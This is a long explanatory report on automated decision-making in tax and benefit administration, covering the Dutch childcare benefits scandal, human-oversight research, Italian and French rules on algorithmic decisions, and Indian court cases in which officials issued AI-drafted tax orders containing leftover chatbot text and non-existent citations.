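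Among the thousand highest scores for childcare benefit, single parents, families with incomes below 20,000 euros and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. So were families with several children in childcare, long hours or a long journey to the childcare. This may be partly because poorer families receive the largest benefits, but the ministry could not rule out bias. Staff had evaluated the model's technical performance and the money it brought in, but gave too little attention to whom it selected.

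### How nationality entered the process

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The model counted people with dual nationality as Dutch. The department had included the indicator partly because a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claim benefits, and partly because staff had found more mistakes in foreigners' applications. As the model received more examples of correct applications from foreigners, the indicator lost its predictive value, and the department removed it from the childcare model in October 2018.

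Nationality has some bearing on eligibility, because a foreigner must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to receive the benefit. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it marked a French nurse with the right to live in the country the same way as someone whose permit had expired. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the nationality indicator unlawful because the department could have used less intrusive data. It also found the indicator discriminatory, because the distinction bore no reasonable and proportionate relation to its aim.

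Officials used nationality more freely than the model did. From 2013 a joint anti-fraud team, CAF, investigated childminding agencies and others suspected of organising fraud. For this, staff retrieved the parents' nationalities, including the second nationality of Dutch citizens, which the department had no need to hold. In one case, 120 to 150 people had claimed false tax deductions for gifts through an internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In January 2014 the department responded by searching for all recent benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality, and found 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. In its own analysis, the department found no clear link between nationality and abuse.

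No algorithm prompted that search. The team sometimes looked up risk scores to add to a suspicion, but the tax administration told the authority that it did not use the model to choose its cases. The authority had reason to be careful with such assurances, because in 2017 the administration had said that it held no data on dual nationality and did not select people by nationality. Two years later the administration admitted to the authority that this was wrong or incomplete.

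In December 2021 the authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for these violations. According to Nextens, a Dutch publisher of tax information, the authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, considered them particularly serious because people have no choice about dealing with the government. In April 2022 the authority imposed a second fine, of 3.7 million euros, for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, but neither fine compensated any parents.

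### How a gap of 500 euros could cost 9,000

Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves and be able to prove that they had paid the full bill. The law did not specify what should happen if they could prove payment of only part of it. The department decided that such parents were entitled to nothing for the whole year. From 2011 the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, accepted this reading, which became known as "all or nothing".

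*Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019), the Ministerie van Financiën decree that ended the practice, gives the example of a nursery that charges 10,000 euros for the year. The parent receives an advance of 9,000 euros, or 90%, and should add 1,000 euros, but pays the nursery only 9,500 euros in total.

| Euros | All or nothing | Since October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare bill | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Advance received | 9,000 | 9,000 |
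| Paid to the nursery | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Final benefit | 0 | 8,550 |
| Amount reclaimed | 9,000 | 450 |

The new calculation applies the same 90% to the 9,500 euros the parent actually paid. She owes the nursery 500 euros in both cases, but under the old reading she also had to repay 9,000 euros that she had already spent on childcare.

The gaps in real cases could be even smaller. Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the Council of State's review of its own rulings, mentions a parent who could not account for 190 euros and had to repay thousands. Nextens reports that in another case the department reclaimed a full year's benefit over a difference of 115 euros. The Council ruled for that parent in April 2019.

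In the first cases, some parents had no proof of any payment, and one couple could account for only 1,600 of the 60,000 euros they had received. The Council considered the strict reading appropriate in these cases and then extended it to people who had proved nearly all their payments.

The department defended the rule as a deterrent. Suppose a parent who withholds 500 euros has a one in ten chance of getting caught, and the nursery never collects the money. If the department reclaims only 450 euros, withholding costs her 45 euros on average and saves her 500. If it reclaims 9,000, the average cost rises to 900 euros, which is more than she saves.

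This argument has merit, but the rule treated a parent who lost a receipt the same as one who cheated. The department could have reclaimed the 450 euros from both and fined the cheat. Since that would have deterred fraud without ruining anyone else, the rule fails the test of necessity. Reclaiming 18 times the missing amount for an honest mistake is also plainly excessive.

### Why the courts took eight years

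When the government drafted the benefits law, the Council of State's advisory division warned that a scheme on this scale needed a hardship clause, which would let the department depart from the rules when the result was unfair. The government did not include one, and parliament voted down amendments to add it. The Council's judges later treated the omission as deliberate. They also knew that members of parliament were demanding tougher action against benefit fraud.

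The district court in Rotterdam was already making recoveries proportionate. It explained its reasoning in a letter to the Council of State, whose judges discussed it in 2014 but never replied. From 2016 the Council softened the rule slightly, for example by limiting recoveries to the previous five years and ignoring rounding differences. It also steered many cases towards settlements. The settlements helped the parents concerned, but the Council now thinks they distracted it from changing the rule. Robodebt similarly continued despite defeats in individual cases.

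On 23 October 2019, the Council abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in two rulings. One allowed the department to set the benefit in proportion to what a parent had paid. The parents in that case had received 15,937 euros for 2014 and could not account for 2,174 euros of that.

Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) reproduce and comment on the other ruling, which concerned a mother of five on a minimum income. In 2011 the department reclaimed 34,566 euros from her after she did not answer its requests for information. The money had gone to a childminding agency's bank account, and a criminal court later convicted two people from the agency over false applications, including hers. The mother said that hardly any of the childcare had taken place. The department took until March 2017 to reject her objection, and maintained that the applicant was responsible regardless of who had received the money.

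The law stated that the recipient "owes" the full overpaid amount, which the Council had always read as requiring the department to reclaim all of it. The Council now held that the department could decide how much to reclaim and had to weigh the consequences for the person against the purpose of the recovery. It found that full recovery from a victim of the agency's crimes was disproportionate and that the department had not adequately explained why it had not reduced the demand.

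The two rulings call for different kinds of decision. A program can apply 90% to the amount paid, and from 2013 to 2019 such a program would have treated most parents with small gaps better than an official who followed the courts. The mother's case needed someone to read her objection, connect it with the criminal convictions and decide what was fair to reclaim. Officials did read it, but the courts held at the time that officials had no power to reduce the demand.

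In 2021 the Council apologised for keeping to the strict reading for too long. Most legal scholars who have since written about that reading consider it wrong, although a minority defend it. Parliament has added a hardship clause and a duty of proportionality to the benefits law.

### The model's share of the blame

The demand to the mother of five predates the model by almost two years, and so does the Council's first acceptance of the strict reading. If officials received 100 childcare applications a month from the model while it was in use, it selected about 8,000 in total. The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, out of roughly 70,000 who applied. The number of selections is uncertain, but the model probably did not bring most of these parents to the department's attention.

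It still did harm by concentrating checks on poor families, single parents and foreigners, because under the strict reading parents could lose a year's benefit over any mistake found in a check. Under a proportionate rule, the same biased selection would have led to unfair delays and requests for paperwork, but seldom to financial ruin.

### Compensation in 2026

Recognised parents generally receive at least 30,000 euros, and can claim more if their losses were greater. The government had finished nearly all full assessments of parents' cases by the end of 2025, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Claims for further losses are taking much longer. In September 2026 the government told parliament that it might miss its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. One reason is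 slow progress on objections, according to a follow-up letter from October in 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026).

Parents can choose between two routes. At the SGH foundation, they tell their story and staff work out the damage. Through the online service MijnHerstel, they list their losses themselves and may receive an offer after a month, about a third of the time SGH needs. Four out of five still choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Many may choose it because they want somebody to listen to them after the department failed to do so for years.

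Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 claims a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet the target. At the current pace, it would complete 4,500 claims in the 15 months from October 2026 instead of the required 10,100 or so, and more than half of these parents would still be waiting in 2028.

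### Does human review work?

Many laws on automated decisions rely on an official to catch the program's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". The 41 documents rarely cite evidence that human oversight works, and most of the research Green surveys suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect.

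Green's second objection is that human oversight makes bad systems acceptable. An authority can adopt a faulty program because an official will check it, and then blame the official when something goes wrong. Green would instead require the authority to justify the program in writing before using it, with evidence that any planned human review is effective. The public would then have to review and approve this justification. An authority should not use a program that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even if an official checks it.

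The experimental evidence is more mixed. In 2023 the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts after receiving advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiments found no automation bias in this sense. In one of the experiments with members of the public, people followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whoever gave it. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the benefits scandal had just made them alert to discrimination.

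These results are less reassuring than they seem, because people who trust an algorithm no more than an expert may still trust both too much. A volunteer considering one invented case also has more time and attention for it than an official with many files to finish by a deadline.

In a larger experiment, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from a program. They followed a discriminatory program as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests before fairness and that they needed guidance on when to override the advice. Tax officials with monthly targets may face similar pressure, though none took part in the experiment.

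Regulators would find it hard to tell good oversight from bad. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to test it in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* With a checklist, regulators can cheaply confirm that an official has had training and can stop the system, but not that the official notices errors. They can measure this with an experiment, but it costs far more and its result may not apply in another office or after a software update. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, using experiments where the checklist leaves doubt.

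A tax authority could run a simple version itself by adding 50 files with known errors to the officials' normal work, without telling them which ones. If the officials found 20, the authority would know that review was missing 60% of such errors. It should also count how often officials changed a correct result, because an official who rejects every result will find every error.

### Time, reasons and authority

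Defenders of human review reply that most failures come from giving officials an impossible job. Officials can improve a decision if they can obtain new facts, but not if they can only look at a score and decide whether to trust it. In Britain, HMRC restored thousands of child benefit payments after it checked claimants' payroll records, which were not in the travel data.

On this view, officials need enough time to examine the file, an explanation of the program's result, and the authority to overrule it. Dutch officials clearly lacked the last two. The department did not tell them why it had selected an application, and until 2019 the courts left them no room to reduce a recovery. They may have had more time, since the department matched the number of files to the staff available, but the long delays suggest it was still not enough.

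Officials also need authority inside their own organisation. In March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the department had acted carelessly when it abruptly stopped payments to parents in one of the anti-fraud team's investigations. After the ruling, Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax administration and now the state secretary responsible for compensation, wrote an internal memo that criticised the administration's conduct and advised it to compensate the parents. According to an investigation cited by the Council of State, the administration did nothing with the memo.

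The department's plan for a replacement model took account of some of these problems. The model would select applications by fixed signals, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession. The official would know the signal, tell the applicant about it and could help with the form instead of cutting the benefit. Knowing the signal lets an official ask a precise question that the applicant can answer. The Ministerie van Financiën reported a pilot with 500 housing benefit applications in late 2021.

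### Checking a computed property value

The person affected by a decision often knows the facts better than an official does, and can also find the program's mistakes if the authority reveals what information it used.

Dutch municipalities value every home each year, largely with software that compares it with recent sales. The value affects local property tax and the owner's income tax. On 17 August 2018 the Supreme Court, the country's highest tax court, ruled that if a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process and the person concerned wants to check it, the authority must let them inspect and verify the choices, data and assumptions behind it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the two sides would not be on an equal footing, and the owner could face a decision from a "black box".

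Suppose a municipality values a house by comparing it with a similar one of 120 square metres that sold for 360,000 euros, or 3,000 euros per square metre. It records the owner's house as 130 square metres and assumes that prices have since risen by 5%, which gives a value of 409,500 euros. If the owner sees these figures, she can point out that her house also measures 120 square metres, which lowers the value to 378,000 euros. She can also argue that the other house had a new kitchen, or that prices in her street have not risen. If she sees only the final value, she can do little more than say that it seems high.

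The ruling also covers partly automated decisions, so a municipality cannot avoid it by having an official sign the valuation. This goes further than the GDPR, which guarantees an explanation only for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. It is less clear whether the ruling would have helped parents find out why the benefits model selected them, because its score did not determine the amount of their benefit.

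### Explaining rule-based decisions

The tax administration has worked on software that produces such explanations. Its staff already use a tool called ALEF to write tax rules in a restricted form of Dutch that lawyers can read and a computer can execute. *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues, 2023) adds a way to question the result. The method stores the rules and data as a network that links every outcome to the rules and facts that produced it.

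They tested the idea on the interest that taxpayers owe on late payments. If a taxpayer asks why she has to pay, an employee asks the system, which shows the rule that applied, a link to the statute and the conditions that her case met, such as the date of an overdue payment. The employee then explains the answer to the taxpayer. The method also provides for other questions, such as how the result would change if a fact were different.

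The specialists who write the rules can use the same network to look for mistakes, checking whether the program uses every piece of information it receives and can produce every result it should. If it has no way to work out the date on which interest starts, for instance, the system shows them what is missing. This could prevent an error in thousands of decisions, whereas a taxpayer gets an explanation only after the decision has been made.

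The method can show that a program followed its rules, but not that the rules are fair. If a parent had to repay 9,000 euros, an explanation produced with this method could have cited the all-or-nothing rule and the missing 500 euros, and it would have been clear and correct under the case law of the time. A list of rules also cannot justify an assumption within them. If a valuation program adds 5% for rising prices, the owner also needs to see the sales from which the municipality derived that figure.

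## Italy and France: AI as support for a decision that stays with an official

The Italian and French tax authorities use AI to find cases for officials to examine. Officials who decide with the help of software need to be able to overrule it, which Dutch benefit officials often could not do. Italian law requires that an official be able to check and reject an algorithm's output. France lets software decide alone in some cases, but not if the software can rewrite its own rules.

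### The teachers and the algorithm

Italy's rule grew out of a dispute over teacher assignments. The 2015 "Buona Scuola" ("Good School") reform included a large recruitment plan, and the education ministry used an algorithm to assign and transfer teachers. In 2016 the algorithm sent thousands of them to the wrong posts, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Italy*.

The regional administrative court in Rome rejected the method altogether. Carloni (2020), in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, quotes its view that an authority may not hand a procedure over to an impersonal mechanism, however large or complicated the procedure is. The court held that computers could assist the official in charge of a case but never replace that official's own investigation and judgement.

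The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, took the opposite view in judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019. It held that courts should generally encourage software that leads directly to the final decision if the procedure is standardised, the data are certain and verifiable, and the authority has no discretion. Such software saves time and prevents an official's negligence or bad faith from affecting the result. Filodiritto's *Law and Policy of the Media in a Comparative Perspective* calls this a U-turn in the case law, but the Rome court did not follow at once and repeated its objections in September 2019.

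The Council nevertheless found the ministry's procedure defective because nobody could tell why the algorithm had not met the teachers' legitimate expectations. The judgment thus accepted decisions made without an official but required an explanation for them. It even allowed for cases in which a judge would be the first human to assess what the software had done.

### What the official must be able to do

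In judgment 8472 of 13 December 2019, Italy's Council of State stopped limiting algorithms to decisions without discretion and set three conditions for using them: people must be able to know the algorithm, it must not be the sole basis of the decision, and it must not discriminate.

To meet the condition on knowledge, an authority must disclose who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it reaches a result, and which data and priorities it uses. *Italy* (Galetta and D'Ancona, 2026) adds that the authority must provide the source code and an explanation that an ordinary citizen can understand. The authority must also explain the program's instructions and operation to show that the program follows the law. The condition on discrimination comes from recital 71 of the GDPR, which the EU's Court of Justice later followed in SCHUFA.

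The remaining condition requires a human contribution capable of "checking, validating or refuting" the automatic decision. Suppose a program flags an electrician in Bologna who declared 18,000 euros of income although his invoices add up to 31,000. An official must be able to open the invoices, because a "high risk" label alone is not enough to confirm or refute the result. If the invoices show that a customer cancelled a job worth 13,000 euros and the electrician issued a credit note, the official must also have the power to close the case.

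Carloni also treats a decision as left to the machine if the machine's result was decisive and the official could not re-examine its reasoning. By this test, the temporary staff who stopped British child benefit payments because of a data match, without opening the payroll records, probably left the decision to the machine.

Carloni notes that the required human contribution can come after the software has produced its result, as a check. On this reading, the electrician could receive a demand first and reach an official by disputing it. D'Ancona's answer to the Lupin case is similar, since it gives her a right to have the authority review the automatic decision with a human involved. Italian case law may therefore differ less than it seems from the German system, in which software issues the assessment and an official handles the objection. However, Carloni adds that a fully automated procedure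 needs a law that provides for it.

Italy's Council of State does not hear tax disputes, which go to separate tax courts and then to the Court of Cassation. The Council's conditions apply to tax only as general principles, and a tax court could interpret them differently.

### Law 132/2025

Italy's AI law of 23 September 2025, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), is stricter about when a person must be involved. Under Article 14, public bodies may use AI only to support decisions. They must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the person in charge, who remains solely responsible for the decision. They must also keep their use of AI traceable and let those affected learn how the AI works. A system in which AI issues tax demands and a person looks only at the disputed ones would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

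Article 14 is weaker than the rule for courts in Article 15, which requires judges themselves to decide every question about the interpretation of the law, the facts and the evidence. Article 14 does not mention any of these, so a tax official could arguably use a model to weigh the evidence and personally make only the final decision.

Article 14 also requires public bodies to comply with the staff and money they already have, so the law does not provide more people to examine cases if AI produces more of them. Under Article 3, the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act. An authority might cite this to argue for reading Article 14 narrowly, though the better view is that Article 14 regulates how officials decide, not how developers build their systems.

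The law uses the AI Act's definition of AI, so it does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. The Council of State had already distinguished traditional algorithms from machine learning in judgment 7891 of 2021, quoted by the public employees' union CISL FP (2025).

More detailed rules may follow in Italy. In July 2026 the government sent parliament a draft decree of 51 articles, reproduced in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). One chapter covers AI in education, the professions, work, healthcare and public administration. The government asked parliament to treat the draft as urgent, although the data protection authority had not yet given its opinion.

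### How the Italian revenue agency selects taxpayers

Italy's revenue agency, the Agenzia delle Entrate, uses machine learning to look for suspicious patterns. Galetta and D'Ancona describe a tool called Vera, based on the budget law for 2020, which compares information about taxpayers from different databases, including records of their dealings with banks. The agency can replace names with codes while it looks for risk criteria. It then uses the criteria to choose whom to audit and to encourage others to correct their returns.

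Italy's data protection authority has set conditions for selecting suspected tax evaders in this way. The tax agency must check the quality of the data and the logic of the processing. Before it summons a selected taxpayer, qualified staff must carefully assess whether the taxpayer's overall position is consistent. The agency must also tell the taxpayer what information to provide and what happens if they do not respond. These conditions are more useful than Article 14's general wording because they specify what the official must examine and when.

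Particle's *Italian Tax Agency Identifies 200,000 Total Evaders* reports that Italy's tax agency examined about 17 million taxpayers' positions in 2025. It found about 116,000 people who had not filed a required return and 86,000 unknown to the tax registry. Finding them may have required little more than comparing lists. The agency planned to send more than 2.4 million letters in 2026 inviting people to correct their tax affairs, with human review before any enforcement. Sistema Ratio, a professional publisher, gives a target of 320,000 substantive assessments for the same year.

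The agency's internal rules on AI bar staff from using freely available software that the agency has not validated, and require them always to verify the results of the tools they may use, according to Mobili and Parente's *The Inland Revenue Agency's stakes for the use of absolute Ai*. In December 2025 an association of tax lawyers said it had heard of "hallucinated" assessments, presumably caused by improper use of AI. The agency replied that it bars generative AI from producing assessments directly, according to Finanza e Fisco's *Atti “allucinati”, la risposta istituzionale dell’Ade* (2025). The lawyers gave no details of any case, so their claim is not good evidence that such assessments existed. If they did, an official had presumably issued them without checking the text.

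In May 2026 the agency denied press reports that it used AI to check taxpayers' social media. Finanza e Fisco's *Controlli fiscali sui social e IA* (2026) reports that the agency also denied running an algorithm on bank movements. Galetta and D'Ancona, by contrast, write that Vera compares data from databases and the web to examine financial relations. Both accounts could be accurate if the tool uses account balances or yearly totals instead of individual payments. Taxpayers cannot easily find out whether it does, although Article 14 entitles them to know how the agency's AI works.

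### The French limit on algorithms that revise their own rules

French authorities can take some individual decisions by algorithm alone, and a 2018 law widened this power. A group of senators challenged the law, fearing that self-learning programs would in effect make rules that nobody had adopted or could know in advance. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld the power because the law set safeguards on its use (decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018).

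An authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the main features of how the algorithm works. If the person asks the authority to reconsider, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. It also may not let an algorithm alone make a decision based on sensitive data, such as health data.

The authority must also control the algorithm well enough to explain, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm treated the person's case. The Council concluded that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis of a decision if it can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

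Suppose a model learns from each week's audits and changes the weight it gives to restaurant deposits without anyone's approval. It could not issue tax demands on its own. If engineers stopped the learning and the authority validated the resulting model, this prohibition would no longer apply, though Finland's stricter rule still would. The authority would also still have to explain the result to each taxpayer in detail, which could be impossible if the model were a large neural network.

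The decision also bars an authority from relying solely on an algorithm to decide a case if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works because the law protects that information. This matters in tax because the source code of anti-fraud programs is secret. If the authority keeps a program's principles secret too, an official has to make the decision.

Other French rules make that official produce evidence. Maximilien Lanna, the French contributor to Zußner and Wang, explains that taxpayers can obtain the documents the authority is using against them. If the authority corrects a return, it must show that the correction is justified, and it always bears the burden of proof for a penalty. A risk score does not meet either requirement. However, the taxpayer bears the burden when the authority makes an assessment of its own motion, for example because the taxpayer failed to file a return.

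### Finding swimming pools from the air

An in-ground swimming pool increases the property tax on a French home, typically by about 200 euros a year. Owners have to declare their pools, but many did not. In October 2021 the tax administration began testing software developed by Capgemini and Google in nine départements.

The software examines aerial photographs from the national mapping institute and marks shapes that look like pools. It locates each shape on the land register and checks whether the property's tax records mention a pool. If they do not, an official looks at the image and the file before the administration asks the owner to declare the pool or explain why it is not taxable.

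In April 2022 the French press reported that the model had an error rate of about 30% and mistook solar panels and other objects for pools. By August the administration had found 20,356 undeclared pools and expected about 10 million euros in additional tax. This is about 490 euros per pool, more than two years' typical tax, probably because many bills also covered earlier years.

The effect of the official's check depends on what the error rate measured. If 30% of the marks sent to officials were wrong throughout the trial, officials would have examined about 29,100 marks to find the 20,356 real pools, and rejected about 8,700. At two minutes per mark, the checks would have taken less than 1,000 hours. Without them, thousands of households would have received a letter about a pool they did not have, or a tax bill for it if the system were fully automated.

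The owner's reply can correct mistakes that the official cannot see. A removable above-ground pool is not taxable, but it may look the same from the air as one that is. The owner may also have filled in the pool since the photograph was taken. Asking for an explanation is a mild measure when about 200 euros a year is at stake, so the procedure is easy to defend as proportionate.

The administration later extended the search across mainland France. Press reports in 2024 put the total at more than 140,000 pools and the additional tax at about 40 million euros. The administration also wanted to detect undeclared extensions, such as verandas. Antoine Magnant, then its deputy head, said in 2022 that the software first had to tell a large structure from a dog kennel or a children's playhouse. If the software confused them, an official would find the error harder to correct from a photograph, because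 the tax on a building depends on its floor area and use.

None of these figures shows how many pools the software missed, for example under trees or covers. Owners of those pools still avoid the tax, and an official who sees only what the software marked cannot find the pools.

### When thousands of results reach one official

The French official had an easy task. A solar panel is recognisable in seconds, the photograph and the tax record are both on the screen, and about three in ten marks may be wrong, so the official has a reason to stay alert. Reviewing the output of an Italian fraud model is much harder, because the official may have to understand a business's invoices, bank records and contracts to discover that a suspicious pattern has an innocent explanation.

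Article 14 sets no minimum time for this review. Spending five minutes on each of the 320,000 assessments planned for 2026 would take about 27,000 hours, or a year's work for 17 officials. Spending four hours on each would take about 800 officials a year. In both cases an official would be formally responsible for every assessment, but only the longer review would give them a realistic chance of refuting the software's result.

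In a 1995 judgment cited by Carloni, the Council of State favoured computers for repetitive work because, unlike people, they do not lose concentration after doing the same task for some time. This is a good argument for automating calculations, but it also counts against relying on an official to approve one computed result after another as a safeguard. The evidence on automation bias gives little reason to expect that legal responsibility alone will keep officials alert.

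Holding officials responsible may even encourage them to agree with the software. An official who drops a flagged case may have to explain the decision if the taxpayer turns out to be a fraudster. An official who pursues the case can cite the flag as the reason, and if the flag was wrong, the taxpayer will probably suffer for it.

Article 14 may not cover letters sent before a formal decision, because it concerns decisions and a letter that only invites someone to correct a return does not decide anything. Yet Sistema Ratio warns that ignoring a letter, replying late or sending inconsistent documents can bring an assessment closer. If nobody checked the letter, the official who later opens the file may treat the taxpayer's silence as a further sign of evasion.

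Article 14 requires AI use to be traceable, which could make the rule more effective. If the agency recorded which documents officials opened, how long they spent on them and how often they rejected the AI's result, a court could tell whether they had reviewed the cases. However, the article does not explicitly require records of the officials' work.

### Does the rule forbid harmless automation?

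If an employee's wages and withheld tax match the employer's report exactly and she is due a refund of 300 euros, a program with fixed rules can calculate and pay it. Law 132/2025 does not prevent this, because such a program is not AI under the law's definition. Judgment 2270 would encourage it. Judgment 8472 is harder to satisfy because it requires a human contribution even when the algorithm is simple, but Carloni's reading would allow the human check to come later, if the employee disputes the amount.

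Italy already automates decisions that are less favourable to the person affected than a refund. Galetta and D'Ancona mention the Highway Code, which permits automatic detection of speeding and driving without insurance. Case law requires technical approval of the detection device.

The tax agency is also extending rule-based calculation. A measure of 28 August 2026 from the Agenzia delle Entrate (2026) covers businesses that have not filed their annual VAT return. The agency calculates the tax from electronic invoices and till receipts, and sends the business a list of the documents it used. The business then has sixty days to point out missing or misread data, and its local tax office handles the reply. The list is a more useful check than having an official add up the invoices again, because the business can see at once if an invoice appears twice.

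The rule forbids some harmless uses of learned models. Suppose 100,000 people claim small refunds and a well-tested model finds no sign of error in 90,000 of the claims. Article 14 would not let the agency pay these based on the model's result alone, so a person would have to decide. At five minutes each, this would take 7,500 hours and delay payments that nobody disputes. The possible loss to the state is a reason to check a random sample, but not a strong reason to make all 90,000 people wait. An official could perhaps test the model and then approve the whole batch, but this would probably not respect the decision-making power that Article 14 gives to a person.

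Defenders of the rule can accept some inefficiency because their main argument is that people have a right to be judged by another person. *L'evoluzione digitale del sistema tributario*, an Italian article on tax and technology, says this right is natural or fundamental and holds however sophisticated an algorithm becomes. It adds that people need to attribute a decision to "someone" and not to "something". Better software cannot refute this argument. But the argument concerns judgements about people, and it has little force when a program subtracts the tax due from the tax withheld. Someone about to receive the correct refund also has little apparent reason to insist on the right.

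A more practical defence is that a simple rule is harder to evade. If the law allowed AI to decide "harmless" cases alone, the authority would choose which cases were harmless, and would be under pressure to count more cases as harmless whenever it was short of staff. A refund that looks routine may also be too low because the authority's data omit a deductible expense. These are good reasons to limit an exception to claims that the authority grants in full, and to let the taxpayer reach an official afterwards, but not to require an official to examine each claim before the authority pays it.

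## India: tax notices drafted with AI and signed by officials

In 2025 and 2026, Indian courts overturned several tax and customs decisions because the officials who signed them had relied, or seemed to have relied, on AI-generated text. Formally, these were all cases of decision support, because an official with legal authority issued each document, as the Italian rule on AI would also require.

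Most of the cases concern the goods and services tax (GST), a tax much like VAT that India introduced in 2017. Central and state government officers administer it. An officer who thinks a business has underpaid sends it a show-cause notice, which sets out the allegation and asks why the business should not have to pay. After the business replies, the officer issues an order. The business can appeal, or petition the High Court of its state if the procedure was unlawful.

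### The duty to apply one's own mind

Indian law expects the officer authorised to decide a case to examine the facts independently, which the courts call "applying their mind". The officer acts partly as a judge, in a dispute to which the officer's own department is a party. Long before chatbots, courts used this rule to cancel orders in which an officer had merely followed a superior's instructions or signed a standard text. The rule concerns how the officer reached the decision, not whether the tax is correct, so an order for the right amount of tax can still break it.

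Suppose an officer finds that a textile trader's tax returns show 500,000 rupees less in sales than her customers' records. The officer has to read the trader's explanation that the customers sent the goods back, check the delivery papers and decide whether to believe her. A program can calculate the tax on the 500,000 rupees without interfering with this, but one that decides to reject her explanation replaces the officer. Drafting is harder to classify because writing the reasons for a decision often requires choosing them.

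In the Australian case, the tax office did not have to honour the offer in its unread letter because no official had reached a conclusion. The Indian rule instead protects the taxpayer when an official has not thought about the case. This is fairer because the tax authority controls how its officials work.

### A notice that still contained the chatbot's offers

Tax authorities in Amritsar sent the company SRO India a notice dated 2 February 2025, on a form used for unpaid tax, interest or penalties. The file they uploaded ended with text from an AI tool. *AI Has No Statutory Authority* (Taxo.online, 2026) reports that this text included "make it lethal", "add OIO version", and suggestions to strengthen the order with case law, rebuttals and findings. Chatbots often end a draft by offering to write another version, so the tool probably added this text without the officer requesting it.

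OIO stands for order-in-original, the officer's formal decision. The notice was supposed to open the case and let the company answer, but the tool was already offering to write the decision and rebut arguments the company might not have made yet. The officer may not have accepted the offer, but an officer who can get the allegation and the decision from the same program in one sitting has little reason to wait for the reply.

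The State's lawyer told the Punjab and Haryana High Court that someone had uploaded the AI text by mistake. Bar & Bench's *P&H High Court sets aside GST notice which contained AI suggestions* reports that the court rejected this explanation on 7 July 2026. The court found that the officer had relied primarily on the AI tool, and held that the statute did not permit using such a tool to prepare and issue a show-cause notice. It quashed the notice and everything that followed from it, but left the authority free to decide again after examining the facts independently.

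The leftover text proves that the officer used AI and did not check the end of the file, but the officer may still have looked at the company's returns. The State could have tried to show that the officer had done so with working notes or a calculation made before the draft. The reports mention only its claim that the upload was a mistake, which does not explain how the officer reached the allegation.

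### Court rulings that nobody had looked up

The other cases turned on citations that looked right but referred to nothing, or to a ruling on a different subject.

On 6 October 2025 the Bombay High Court quashed an income tax assessment of the company KMG Wires because the assessment relied on non-existent decisions, according to TaxHeal (2025). The assessment came from India's "faceless" procedure, in which an official whom the taxpayer never meets decides the case on electronic documents. The official had also stated that a supplier had not answered an inquiry, although it had. The court warned that officials with judicial functions must cross-check the output of AI systems, and sent the case back for a new decision. To catch the mistake about the supplier, the official would have had to read the file as well as check the citations.

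Marhabba Overseas, a company in Gujarat, complained that the tax authority had uploaded a show-cause notice without the documents on which it relied. The company filed its defence on 22 September 2025. Four days later, an Additional Commissioner of GST issued an order dismissing the complaint and citing a Supreme Court ruling, Union of India v. Coastal Container Transporters Association. The ruling exists, but the order gave the wrong page number, and the case concerned the classification of a service and whether a company could challenge a notice in the High Court, not access to documents. According to an extract on TaxTMI that appears to come from the same case, the company traced another citation to a Jharkhand High Court ruling that it said had been decided in the taxpayer's favour.

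JurisHour's *CGST Commissioner Relied On AI Generated Case Laws Without Reading Actual Judgements* reports that on 20 February 2026 the Gujarat High Court called the Commissioner's findings "flawed and deceptive". The judges thought the Commissioner had apparently followed AI-generated citations without reading the judgments cited. They suspended the order until they could decide the case, according to TaxGuru, and considered setting rules for how officials use case law. This interim relief did not settle whether the company owed the tax.

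The same court went further in August 2026 and quashed GST orders against a business called Faiz Enterprise. A State Tax Officer in Surat had cancelled the business's GST registration in December 2025 and refused to restore it in March 2026. *Gujarat HC Quashes GST Orders Over AI-Cited Non-Existent Judgments* (Kanoi, 2026) lists three rulings that the officer had cited. One did not exist, and the other two had wrong citations and did not apply to the case. The officer admitted using AI to draft the order, according to *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (Thyagarajan).

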